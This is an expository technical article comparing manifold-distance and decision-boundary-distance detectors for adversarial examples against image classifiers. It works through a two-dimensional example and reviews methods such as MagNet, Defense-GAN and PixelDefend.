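# Detecting Adversarial Examples: Distance to the Data Manifold Compared with Distance to the Decision Boundary

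## Adversarial examples and the two distances used to detect them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. For example, a person still sees a cat in an altered photograph that the classifier labels "dog". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists cases from well before the present wave of neural networks, including spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method, which uses the classifier's gradients to decide how to change the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tested a network that correctly labelled 96.2% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attack that could shift each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range reduced the network's accuracy to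 2.6%.

One response to adversarial examples is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that scores every input and rejects suspicious ones. One family of detectors learns where normal data lie and rejects inputs that are too far away. Another family rejects inputs that are too close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, and does this without learning a model of the data.

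### Scores, norms and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input $x$, for instance an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each of $C$ classes, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. Its label is the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_c f_c(x).$$

In neural networks, these raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the label does not change.

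The margin is the classifier's highest score minus its second highest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses "margin" for a different quantity, the distance from an input to the boundary. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes the score margin ten times larger but doesn't change any label or any distance in input space.

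A norm measures the size of a change $\delta$ to an input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three that attackers commonly use. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker alters 100 pixels of a greyscale image by 0.03 each, the change measures 100 in $\ell_0$, 0.3 in $\ell_2$ and 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, but they let people compare the sizes of changes numerically.

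With a norm in hand, the boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

$$b(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

For a two-class linear classifier with a single score $s(x) = w^\top x + c$, whose sign gives the label, the distance to the decision boundary is $b(x) = |s(x)| / \|w\|_2$. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it and is given by the vector $-s(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. Neural networks have no such formula, so iterative solvers search for a small perturbation that changes the label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size of any perturbation they find is an upper bound on the true minimum. A boundary detector for a real network therefore uses an estimate of $b(x)$.

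Scionis and colleagues measure robustness as the smallest change to an input that makes its label differ from the *true* class, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong is at distance zero. A detector cannot use this definition because it has no access to the true class. It can only measure how far the input is from a change in the label that the classifier currently gives, and that distance can be large for a successful adversarial example.

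### Where an attack stops

How large depends on the attack. A one-step attack, of which the fast gradient sign method is the standard case, computes once whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's loss (its numerical measure of error), and then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make. An iterative fixed-budget attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the input back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that both kinds of fixed-budget attack typically end at the edge of this region. They fail if the decision boundary is farther from the input than $\varepsilon$.

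A minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so it ends just past the decision boundary. DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, replaces the classifier with a linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to carry the input across the boundary. On GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, compared with 4.7% for the one-step method using the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images.

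A high-confidence attack continues past the boundary until the wrong class has a large margin. Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack shows how little separates it from a minimum-norm attack. Their solver minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a constant times

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. With $\kappa = 0$ this term stops falling as soon as class $t$ draws level with its strongest rival, and the attack ends at the boundary. With $\kappa = 5$ it keeps falling until class $t$ leads by 5. An iterative attack offers the same choice: Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, observe that the attacker can halt the loop at the first misclassification or push on beyond it.

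In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Early work used the smallest perturbations because they were the right tool for studying how unstable neural networks were, but someone trying to get past a security system has a different goal. Biggio and Roli argue that it is more reasonable to expect an attacker to choose, from the changes that will pass unnoticed, those that make the wrong answer as confident as possible. This implies that the attack most easily caught by a detector that looks for inputs near the decision boundary is the one a serious adversary has least reason to choose.

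### The data manifold

The other distance is measured to the data manifold. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and nearly all points in that space look like static. Images of handwritten digits occupy very little of it and vary in far fewer than 784 ways, such as slant, thickness and loop size. Many researchers therefore assume that normal data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, which is called the data manifold.

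Feinman and colleagues infer that an adversarial perturbation must push an image off the data manifold. Moving an image along the manifold can turn it into a picture of something else, which changes its true class, but an adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's label without changing what the image shows. They treat this intuitive inference as an assumption, and it would fail wherever the classifier makes mistakes on the manifold itself.

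If $M$ is the manifold, the manifold distance of an input is its distance to the nearest point of that surface:

$$d_M(x) = \min_{z \in M} \|x - z\|.$$

A detector can also measure distance to the data manifold among the network's internal features, the numbers that its hidden layers compute from $x$. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that link images with text, formalizes the assumption behind such methods. It assumes that clean inputs have features within some distance $\alpha$ of the manifold, and that adversarial inputs have features at least $\gamma$ away, with $\gamma$ greater than $\alpha$. If both conditions hold, any cut-off between $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ separates clean from adversarial inputs without error.

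The designer of a manifold detector doesn't know $M$, however, and has to fit a model of it to clean data. Every error in that model causes an error in the distance. A boundary detector uses the boundary that the classifier has already learned. NIST notes that most predictive models are discriminative, meaning that they learn only a decision boundary, so a boundary detector has to compute the distance but doesn't need another model that could misrepresent the data.

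### Thresholds and error rates

Either distance can serve as a detector once it has a threshold. A manifold detector flags an input when $d_M(x)$ is above the threshold, and a boundary detector flags it when $b(x)$ is below the threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs flagged. A threshold that catches more adversarial examples generally also flags more clean inputs. Designers commonly fix the FPR first. Roth and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds for a false detection rate of at most about 1%. Where attacks are rare, even a rate that low can make most alarms false. If 100 of a million inputs are adversarial, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% raises about 10,000 alarms, of which 99 are real.

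The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean input, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, including those with unacceptably high false positive rates, a detector with a high AUROC can still have a TPR too low to be useful at an FPR of 1%. Papers also differ in which class they call positive. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) treats normal images as the positive class, so readers have to check which class a rate refers to before they compare numbers.

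### A worked example in the plane

Two dimensions are enough to show how the detectors part company. Let all clean data lie on the horizontal axis, which makes that axis the manifold, and let the true class be positive whenever $x_1$ exceeds 0. The classifier computes

$$s(x) = x_1 + 5x_2 - 0.3$$

and answers "positive" when $s(x)$ is above zero. Its margin is $|s(x)|$, if one gives the two classes the scores $s/2$ and $-s/2$. On clean data $x_2$ is always 0, so the coefficient 5 never affects a clean prediction. What it does is tilt the boundary until it runs almost alongside the data. The distance of any point from the boundary is $|s(x)|/\sqrt{26}$, and for the clean point (1.3, 0), where the score is 1, that comes to 0.196. Without the $x_2$ term it would be 1.0. (In the $\ell_\infty$ norm the tilted boundary is 0.167 away, so the choice of norm matters even in a case this simple.)

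The smallest attack on (1.3, 0) moves at right angles to the boundary, by (−0.038, −0.192), and ends near (1.262, −0.192). Nearly all the movement is vertical, away from the data. The manifold distance becomes 0.192 and the boundary distance becomes 0, or 0.004 if the attacker adds DeepFool's 2% stretch. An attack twice as long in the same direction ends near (1.223, −0.385). The score there is −1, so the classifier is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one, and the boundary distance is again 0.196. Carlini and Wagner's method would produce this point with $\kappa = 1$.

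An attacker can also cause an error without any vertical movement. The boundary crosses the axis at 0.3, but the true class changes at 0, so the classifier is wrong about every clean input in between. Suppose the attacker moves the clean point (0.4, 0) along the axis to (0.2, 0). The true class is still positive and the manifold distance is 0, but the classifier now classifies the point as negative. Both points are 0.020 from the boundary, on opposite sides.

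With a threshold of 0.1 on each score, the detectors give these results:

| Input | Manifold distance | Manifold detector | Boundary distance | Boundary detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (1.3, 0) | 0 | correctly accepted | 0.196 | correctly accepted |
| Clean (0.4, 0) | 0 | correctly accepted | 0.020 | false alarm |
| Smallest attack (1.262, −0.192) | 0.192 | hit | 0 | hit |
| Attack twice as long (1.223, −0.385) | 0.385 | hit | 0.196 | miss |
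| On-manifold error (0.2, 0) | 0 | miss | 0.020 | hit |

Each detector catches two of three attacks, a TPR of 67%. The manifold detector raises no false alarms, while the boundary detector flags one of two clean inputs.

Changing the threshold would not let the boundary detector separate the longer attack from the clean point (1.3, 0), because both points are exactly the same distance from the boundary. For an attack $t$ times as long as the smallest one, the manifold distance is $0.192t$ and the boundary distance is $0.196(t-1)$. A longer attack is therefore easier for the manifold detector to catch and harder for the boundary detector, which at a threshold of 0.1 misses every attack beyond about $t = 1.5$. The on-manifold error at (0.2, 0) has the same two distances as its clean source (0.4, 0), so the boundary detector flags both, and no rule that uses only these two distances can flag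 the error and accept the source.

Over these five points, the manifold score has an AUROC of 0.83 and the boundary score 0.67. These values don't establish a general ranking, because the order reverses when the longer attack is removed from the test set. With the same classifier and clean inputs, the manifold score's AUROC then drops to 0.75 and the boundary score's rises to 0.875.

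## Fitting a model of the data and measuring distance in input space

In the worked example, the distance to the manifold was the height of the point. For photographs, the designer has to estimate the manifold from a finite set of clean images, and each method gives a somewhat different distance.

### Why fit clean data alone

An alternative is to collect adversarial examples and train a second network to recognise them. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, discuss one such detector, whose behaviour depended heavily on its training examples. It flagged many clean images when trained on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones. They conclude that a defender should not have to model the attacker. They train their own detectors only on clean images and leave the classifier unchanged, and they conjecture that their results will hold for attacks they did not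 test.

For that to work, all attacks must share a property that clean data lack. The proposed property is the one Feinman and colleagues assumed, that attacks leave the data manifold. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, state conditions under which this must be so. Suppose each class has its own manifold, these manifolds do not touch, and the classifier separates them. Then the classifier labels every point on the manifolds correctly, so any point it misclassifies must lie off them. The argument is valid, but real classifiers don't separate the manifolds perfectly. The one that Meng and Chen protect on CIFAR-10 classifies only 90.6% of clean test images correctly. Meng and Chen define adversarial examples to exclude such errors, counting misclassified natural images as ordinary test errors and only artificial inputs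 as adversarial. Under that definition, the on-manifold error in the worked example would not be an adversarial example.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, Jha, Jang and colleagues (2018) identify a low-dimensional manifold in which the training samples lie, then use a new input's distance from it to decide whether the input is adversarial. They consider this more tractable than repairing the classifier, since the detector only has to find the inputs on which the classifier is untrustworthy. The detector doesn't need labels for the training samples, and it can work with a classifier that has already been hardened by other means. They focus on PGD attacks because earlier work had argued that a defence against PGD also covers many other attacks that use the classifier's gradient.

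They found that adversarial examples lie farther from the manifold than clean inputs do, and that the distance grows with the attack's confidence, as it did in the worked example. This favours the detector, because Biggio and Roli expect a serious attacker to prefer high-confidence errors. But the distance would not grow if an attack gained its confidence by moving along the manifold, and an attacker who knows the detector has a reason to look for such a direction.

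### Projecting onto nearby training images

The simplest fit has no training stage. A smooth surface looks flat from close up, so the training images nearest to an input should lie roughly on a flat patch of the manifold. Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be those neighbours, $\bar{x}$ their mean, and $V$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the differences $x_i - \bar{x}$. The projection of the input onto the patch, and its distance from it, are

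$$\pi(x) = \bar{x} + VV^\top (x - \bar{x}), \qquad d(x) = \|x - \pi(x)\|_2.$$

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, approximate the manifold locally from 50 nearest neighbours and measure the distance from an adversarial example to its projection onto this approximation. A detector that uses this method has to keep the training set and search it for every input at test time.

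The number of neighbours limits the dimension of the patch. Fifty images span at most 49 dimensions, and a 28 by 28 image has 784. A perturbation in a random direction therefore keeps about $\sqrt{735/784}$, or 97%, of its length after the projection removes the part lying in the patch. Attack directions aren't random, so this is only a rough guide. With a single neighbour, the score is the distance to the nearest training image, which is large for any clean digit in unusual handwriting. With 785 neighbours in general position, the patch fills the whole space, and every input, clean or not, is at distance zero.

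Even with a sensible number of neighbours, the estimate of the manifold may be wrong. Chetan and Kwatra (2022) point out in *Distance Learner* that training points sit a finite distance apart, so on a curved manifold they do not lie exactly on the tangent plane. Two points can also be close in a straight line but far apart along the manifold, as on adjacent turns of a spiral.

### Reconstruction error

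An autoencoder replaces the stored training set with a neural network. An encoder $e$ turns the image into a hidden representation and a decoder $d$ turns that back into an image, so the output is $ae(x) = d(e(x))$. The designer trains both parts to return clean images as accurately as possible, commonly by minimising the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - ae(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

The detection score in MagNet is the reconstruction error $E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$. If the manifold is the set of images that the decoder can produce, $E(x)$ is at least the distance from $x$ to the manifold in the same norm, because $ae(x)$ is on the manifold but may not be the nearest point. Scoring an input takes one pass through the network.

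Meng and Chen set the threshold on held-out clean images. They want it low enough to catch slight perturbations while keeping the false positive rate acceptable for the application. They chose a rate of 0.1% for each detector on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.5% for the reconstruction detector on CIFAR-10. The score also depends on the norm. A large $p$ makes it sensitive to the pixel with the largest difference, while the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute differences over the whole image. On MNIST they used two detectors, one with the $\ell_1$ norm and one with the $\ell_2$ norm.

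Their autoencoders are small, with only three filters in most layers, and some do not compress the image. One of the MNIST detectors keeps the full resolution throughout, so its hidden layers hold 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers for an input of 784. This layout does not force the output onto a low-dimensional surface, so whatever the network has learned about the data must come from the few filters and from training.

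On CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen used a denoising autoencoder, which receives an image with added Gaussian noise and has to return the clean one. There is a neat mathematical reason why this helps. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the denoiser $r$ with the lowest possible squared error satisfies

$$r(x) - x = \sigma^2 \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. The gradient on the right is called the score, and it points towards the region where data are denser. When the noise is small and the input is close to a smooth manifold, $r(x)$ is approximately the nearest point of the manifold, so $\|x - r(x)\|$ approximates the manifold distance. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are denoisers trained at many noise levels. A designer can therefore compute the same kind of distance from a diffusion model, at whichever noise level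 separates attacks from clean inputs best.

Reconstruction error alone has a weakness that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes: it works only if the perturbations are large. MagNet has two further components for the slight ones. A reformer passes $ae(x)$ to the classifier in place of $x$, in the hope that moving the image towards the manifold restores the right label. An additional detector compares the class probabilities that the classifier gives for $x$ and for $ae(x)$, and flags the input if the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, differ too much. It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

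$$\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i/M_i)$.

Very confident classifiers cause a numerical problem here. If the top logit leads by 20 for $x$ and by 10 for $ae(x)$, a two-class softmax gives more than 0.9999 for both, and the difference vanishes. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 before the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.73. This detector is partly a boundary method, since it measures how the classifier's output changes when the input moves a short distance to the manifold.

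The results on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who knows the classifier but not MagNet's parameters include the following:

| Attack | Accuracy without MagNet | Accuracy with MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative, $\ell_2$ budget 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$ | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 0.0% | 93.7% |
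| Carlini and Wagner, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $\ell_0$ | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The right-hand column counts an input as a success if a detector flags it or if the classifier labels the reformed image correctly, so it is not a true positive rate. On MNIST the figure was above 99% for nine of ten attacks, but some of those attacks were weak. The undefended classifier was still 96.8% accurate under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.005.

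In the rows for the two iterative $\ell_2$ attacks, doubling the budget hurts the bare classifier but helps MagNet. Meng and Chen found the reason when they varied the confidence of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 0 to 100. As confidence rises, the image moves away from the manifold, so the detectors catch more and the reformer rescues fewer. Combined accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence, which they call a window of opportunity for the attacker, but it stayed above 80% throughout. This agrees with what Jha and colleagues found, and it also shows that an attack of intermediate strength can be more effective than a weaker or stronger one.

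MagNet generalises to unseen attacks less well than hoped. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against adversarial examples with small $\ell_1$ perturbations, even when the attacker is unaware of the defence. The detectors do not assume a particular attack, but their architecture and norms still suit some perturbations better than others.

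### Searching a generator's latent space

A generator is a network $G$ that maps a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent vector, to an image. If it has learned to produce realistic images, the set of everything it can produce is a model of the manifold, and the distance to it is

$$d_G(x) = \min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2.$$

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) call the resulting defence Invert-and-Classify. It finds the latent vector $z^*$ whose image $G(z^*)$ is closest to the input $x$, then gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The distance between $x$ and $G(z^*)$ can serve as a detection score.

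Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, do this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains in competition with a second network $D$ that tries to tell real images from generated ones. They use the Wasserstein version, whose objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

$D$ learns to give real images higher values than generated ones, and $G$ learns to reduce the difference. The GAN trains on the classifier's training images and needs no labels.

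Finding $z^*$ takes most of the computation. The problem has many local minima, so Defense-GAN runs $L$ steps of gradient descent from each of $R$ random starting points and keeps the best result. With 200 steps from ten starts, one image would need 2,000 passes forward and back through the generator, whereas MagNet's autoencoder needs one forward pass. Samangouei and colleagues argue that the search makes the defence harder to attack than a fixed encoder for attackers who know the defence, because gradients are difficult to compute through the search. However, *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* reports that defences which clean up the input in this way generally perform much worse against such attackers.

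An incomplete search can also make a manifold detector flag clean inputs, because any $z$ it finds gives only an upper bound on $d_G(x)$, which may be too large. An iterative attack likewise gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, but overestimating that distance makes a boundary detector miss attacks.

Samangouei and colleagues show theoretically that if the networks have enough capacity and training converges to the true data distribution, the average distance from a clean image to the generator's nearest output goes to zero. This implies that clean images will score low, but not that adversarial ones will score high, and a detector needs both. Samangouei and colleagues hypothesize that their method removes adversarial noise, and they test this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks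 and Defences*, caution that GANs are hard to train and that Defense-GAN can perform significantly worse when the training goes badly.

### Likelihood in place of distance

Some generative models compute the probability density of an image directly, so the detector needs no search. Song, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each pixel value from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions,

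$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

and training maximises it on clean images. All the pixels of a given image are available at once, so the network can compute every factor in a single pass.

A raw likelihood is hard to interpret, so PixelDefend turns it into a rank. Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, describe the procedure: compute the density of every training image, then see where the new image falls among them. For $N$ training images this gives the p-value

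$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : p(x_i) \leq p(x)\}}{N+1}.$$

If clean test images rank evenly among the training images, a p-value cut-off of 0.01 will flag about 1% of them, so the designer can set the false positive rate without further tuning. Song and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and found that the p-values of clean test images were almost uniform. They then altered test images with several attacks, using a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The p-values departed significantly from uniform, even for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for small perturbations. PixelCNN was trained without information about the attacks or the classifier they fooled.

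PixelDefend can also repair an image by searching for the most probable image within a distance $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the input in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that if this distance is too large, the repair may change what the picture shows, and if it is too small, the image may not return to the distribution of normal images.

Likelihood and manifold distance are related but measure different things. Suppose that clean data consist of points on the manifold plus a little Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Close to a gently curved manifold, the log-density is then roughly

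$$\log p(x) \approx \log p_M(\pi(x)) - \frac{d_M(x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the nearest point of the manifold and $p_M$ is the density of data along it. A low likelihood can mean that the input is far from the manifold. It can also mean that the input is an unusual but perfectly clean image, in a thinly populated part of it.

Bulusu and colleagues describe research in which generative models gave *higher* densities to images unrelated to the training data than to normal ones. One explanation is that the background of a picture dominates the likelihood, so a strange object on a familiar background looks normal. PixelDefend's test would accept such images because it flags only those whose densities rank low.

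### Learning the distance itself

Chetan and Kwatra train a network to output the distance to the data manifold directly. They generate training points at known distances from the manifold, because clean images only provide examples at distance zero.

For each training point $x$ they find its nearest neighbours in the whole training set, assume that neighbours this close lie on the same class's manifold, and apply principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the neighbours vary most. If the manifold has $m$ dimensions, the top $m$ directions approximate the tangent plane at $x$, and all perpendicular directions point away from the manifold. A new point is then

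$$x' = x + \delta_\top \frac{t}{\|t\|} + \delta_\perp \frac{n}{\|n\|},$$

where $t$ is a random vector in the tangent plane and $n$ a random vector perpendicular to it. The step $\delta_\top$ moves the point along the manifold and $\delta_\perp$ moves it off, so its distance is approximately $\delta_\perp$. The network has one output per class and minimises the mean squared error of its predicted distances. The target for the point's own class is $\delta_\perp$, and for all other classes it is a fixed high value. At test time the label is the class with the smallest predicted distance, and a detector can reject any input whose smallest distance exceeds a tolerance. All this takes one pass, because the neighbour searches happen in training.

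The labels are accurate only when the manifold is nearly flat over the length of a step. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.1 followed by an outward step of 0.05 ends at a true distance of 0.055, close to the label of 0.05. With a tangent step of 0.3, the true distance is 0.092, almost double the label.

Chetan and Kwatra tested the method on synthetic data only. In the distance-prediction test with the highest-dimensional manifolds, the two classes were concentric 50-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a 500-dimensional space. The mean squared error on new points near the spheres was about 0.000014, which corresponds to a typical distance error of 0.004. Under PGD attack, the distance network was far more robust than an ordinary classifier and roughly matched classifiers trained on adversarial examples. These results are encouraging, but on the second robustness dataset,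 a pair of intertwined rolled-up sheets, the tangent planes inferred from neighbours were a poor approximation. Chetan and Kwatra therefore used the exact perpendicular directions from the formula of the surface, and nobody has such a formula for photographs. Their version is also less convenient than MagNet because it replaces the classifier and uses class labels.

### Too much capacity and too little

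All these methods train the model to fit clean data. Except in Chetan and Kwatra's method, which trains on off-manifold points, the fit can go wrong in a way that the designer can't detect from the training data. In the extreme case, an autoencoder learns to copy its input. Its reconstruction error is then zero, the best possible value of the training objective, on training images, held-out clean images and adversarial examples alike. A restriction from outside the objective, such as a narrow hidden layer, a small network or noise in the input, prevents this. The designer can't tell from clean data alone whether the restriction is tight enough, and has to try some attacks to find out. This weakens the claim that the approach needs no adversarial examples, because checking the model requires some even though fitting it doesn't.

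A model with too little capacity fails more visibly. It cannot reproduce fine but legitimate detail, so it assigns large distances to clean images. The detector rejects these images at the existing threshold, but raising the threshold to restore the false positive rate lets slight perturbations go undetected.

MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The three CIFAR-10 detectors had false positive targets of 0.5%, 1% and 1%, so if those rates held on the test set, rejections account for at most 2.5 of the 3.8 percentage points lost. The rest would then come from the reformer, whose small autoencoder alters some clean images enough to change their predicted labels.

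A model's approximation error can also appear in tests that compare several kinds of input. Stutz and colleagues constructed adversarial examples on a manifold learned by a generator. The distances of these examples, measured by the nearest-neighbour method, were distributed differently from those of real test images. Stutz and colleagues attribute this difference to the generator's quality.

### False bridges between classes

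Jang and colleagues identified a failure that adding capacity to the generator does not fix. Most generators draw their latent vectors from a single Gaussian distribution, which covers one connected region. The generator is a continuous function, so if one latent vector produces a 3 and another produces an 8, the images produced along the straight line between those vectors change from the 3 to the 8 without a jump. If the real 3s and 8s form separate manifolds, some of these images fall in the gap between the manifolds and belong to neither.

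A detector based on $d_G(x)$ assigns distance zero to every image on such a bridge, even if the generator would almost never sample it, because the search minimises distance regardless of probability. The decision boundary should also run through the gap between classes, so the detector misses these images in a region where misclassified inputs are likely.

Jang and colleagues prove a version of this for noisy data, where points do not lie exactly on a manifold. They consider the set of all points whose density is at least some threshold $\lambda$. Their first theorem shows that if the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, then for some $\lambda$ this set contains the whole manifold and no connected piece of it contains two classes. Their next theorem considers a continuous generator whose latent vectors come from a mixture of $n_Z$ Gaussians, and a true manifold with $n_X$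 separate components. If $n_Z < n_X$, the generator's high-density set and the true one have different numbers of connected pieces, however long the generator is trained, so some points have a high density under the generator but a low density under the true distribution.

To see the effect, they trained generators on three datasets in the plane: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals, and two concentric circles. Each class had 1,000 training points with a little noise. The generator was Real NVP, a reversible network that can in principle produce any point in the plane, so they treated the region of high density as the manifold. "Class-ignorant" generators had one fewer Gaussian than there were classes, while "class-aware" generators had one per class and learned to map each Gaussian to its own class. In plots of the high-density regions, the class-ignorant generators connected the classes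 and the class-aware ones generally kept them separate.

The next experiment measured what this does to Invert-and-Classify. Jang and colleagues took 100 points on each manifold, moved each of them 0.2 away at right angles in both directions, and projected the results back. The error is the distance between the projection and the original point:

| Dataset | Average error, class-ignorant | Average error, class-aware |
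|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Class-aware training cut the error to between 23% and 29% of its former value. But if the perturbation size and the error are in the same units, a perturbed point left unprojected would have an error of 0.2. The class-ignorant projection would then be worse than no projection on all three datasets, and the class-aware projection would still be worse on the spirals.

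Bridges were only one cause. Some searches started near the wrong class and got stuck there, and others ended at a point on none of the manifolds. Class-aware Invert-and-Classify starts a separate search on each manifold, so its advantage in the table comes from both better starting points and better topology. To separate these effects, Jang and colleagues gave the class-ignorant version as many starting points as there were classes and kept the best result. They put each version in front of a deliberately overfitted classifier and mapped the decision regions. The class-aware version still came visibly closer to an ideal projection onto the true manifolds, although they report this comparison only as pictures.

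This fix requires the designer to know how many separate pieces the data manifold has. Jang and colleagues use the number of classes, which is correct for their moons and circles because each class was constructed as one piece. In real data, a single class may have several pieces. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through it and some without. If few people write anything in between, a generator with one Gaussian for the 7s will also connect those two pieces.

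## Measuring distance from normal data inside the classifier

A detector can compare the classifier's internal features instead of pixels. The designer passes clean training images through the network and records the features that one or more layers compute. The detector then scores a new input by how far its features are from the recorded ones.

### Why features instead of pixels

A classifier's last layers usually have far fewer dimensions than the image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a ResNet, a standard image classifier, whose last hidden layer has 512 features. A method that estimates how each pair of dimensions varies together would have to estimate about 4.7 million quantities for the pixels but 131,000 for the features, and CIFAR-10 has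 only 50,000 training images. Earlier layers can be larger than the image, so Lee and colleagues average each channel of a layer over all positions in the picture.

Small changes to an input can also grow as they pass through the network. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If ten successive layers each had a constant of 1.5, a change could become about 58 times as large. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* that these constants exceed 1 in practice, so a change too small to detect in the pixels may be obvious in the last layers.

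But the product of the factors is only an upper limit, and distances between clean images grow too, so a detector needs adversarial changes to grow more than harmless ones. Feinman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing each adversarial example with a copy of the original image with random noise of similar size added. Depending on the attack, 70% to 99% of the adversarial examples had features in a less densely populated region than the noisy copy's features.

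Researchers disagree about which layer to use. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) could separate Carlini and Wagner's attack from clean images only in the dense layers near the end of their CIFAR-10 network. Wójcik and colleagues also found the last layers best for DeepFool, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, although one-step attacks were already detectable in early layers. Lee and colleagues, however, found that early features often worked better than the final ones for DeepFool. Many designers therefore combine several layers and have to decide how much weight to give each.

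A detector built on the classifier's internal representations is also tied to that classifier, as *GraphRectify* (2026) notes. If the owner retrains the classifier, the recorded features are out of date.

### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

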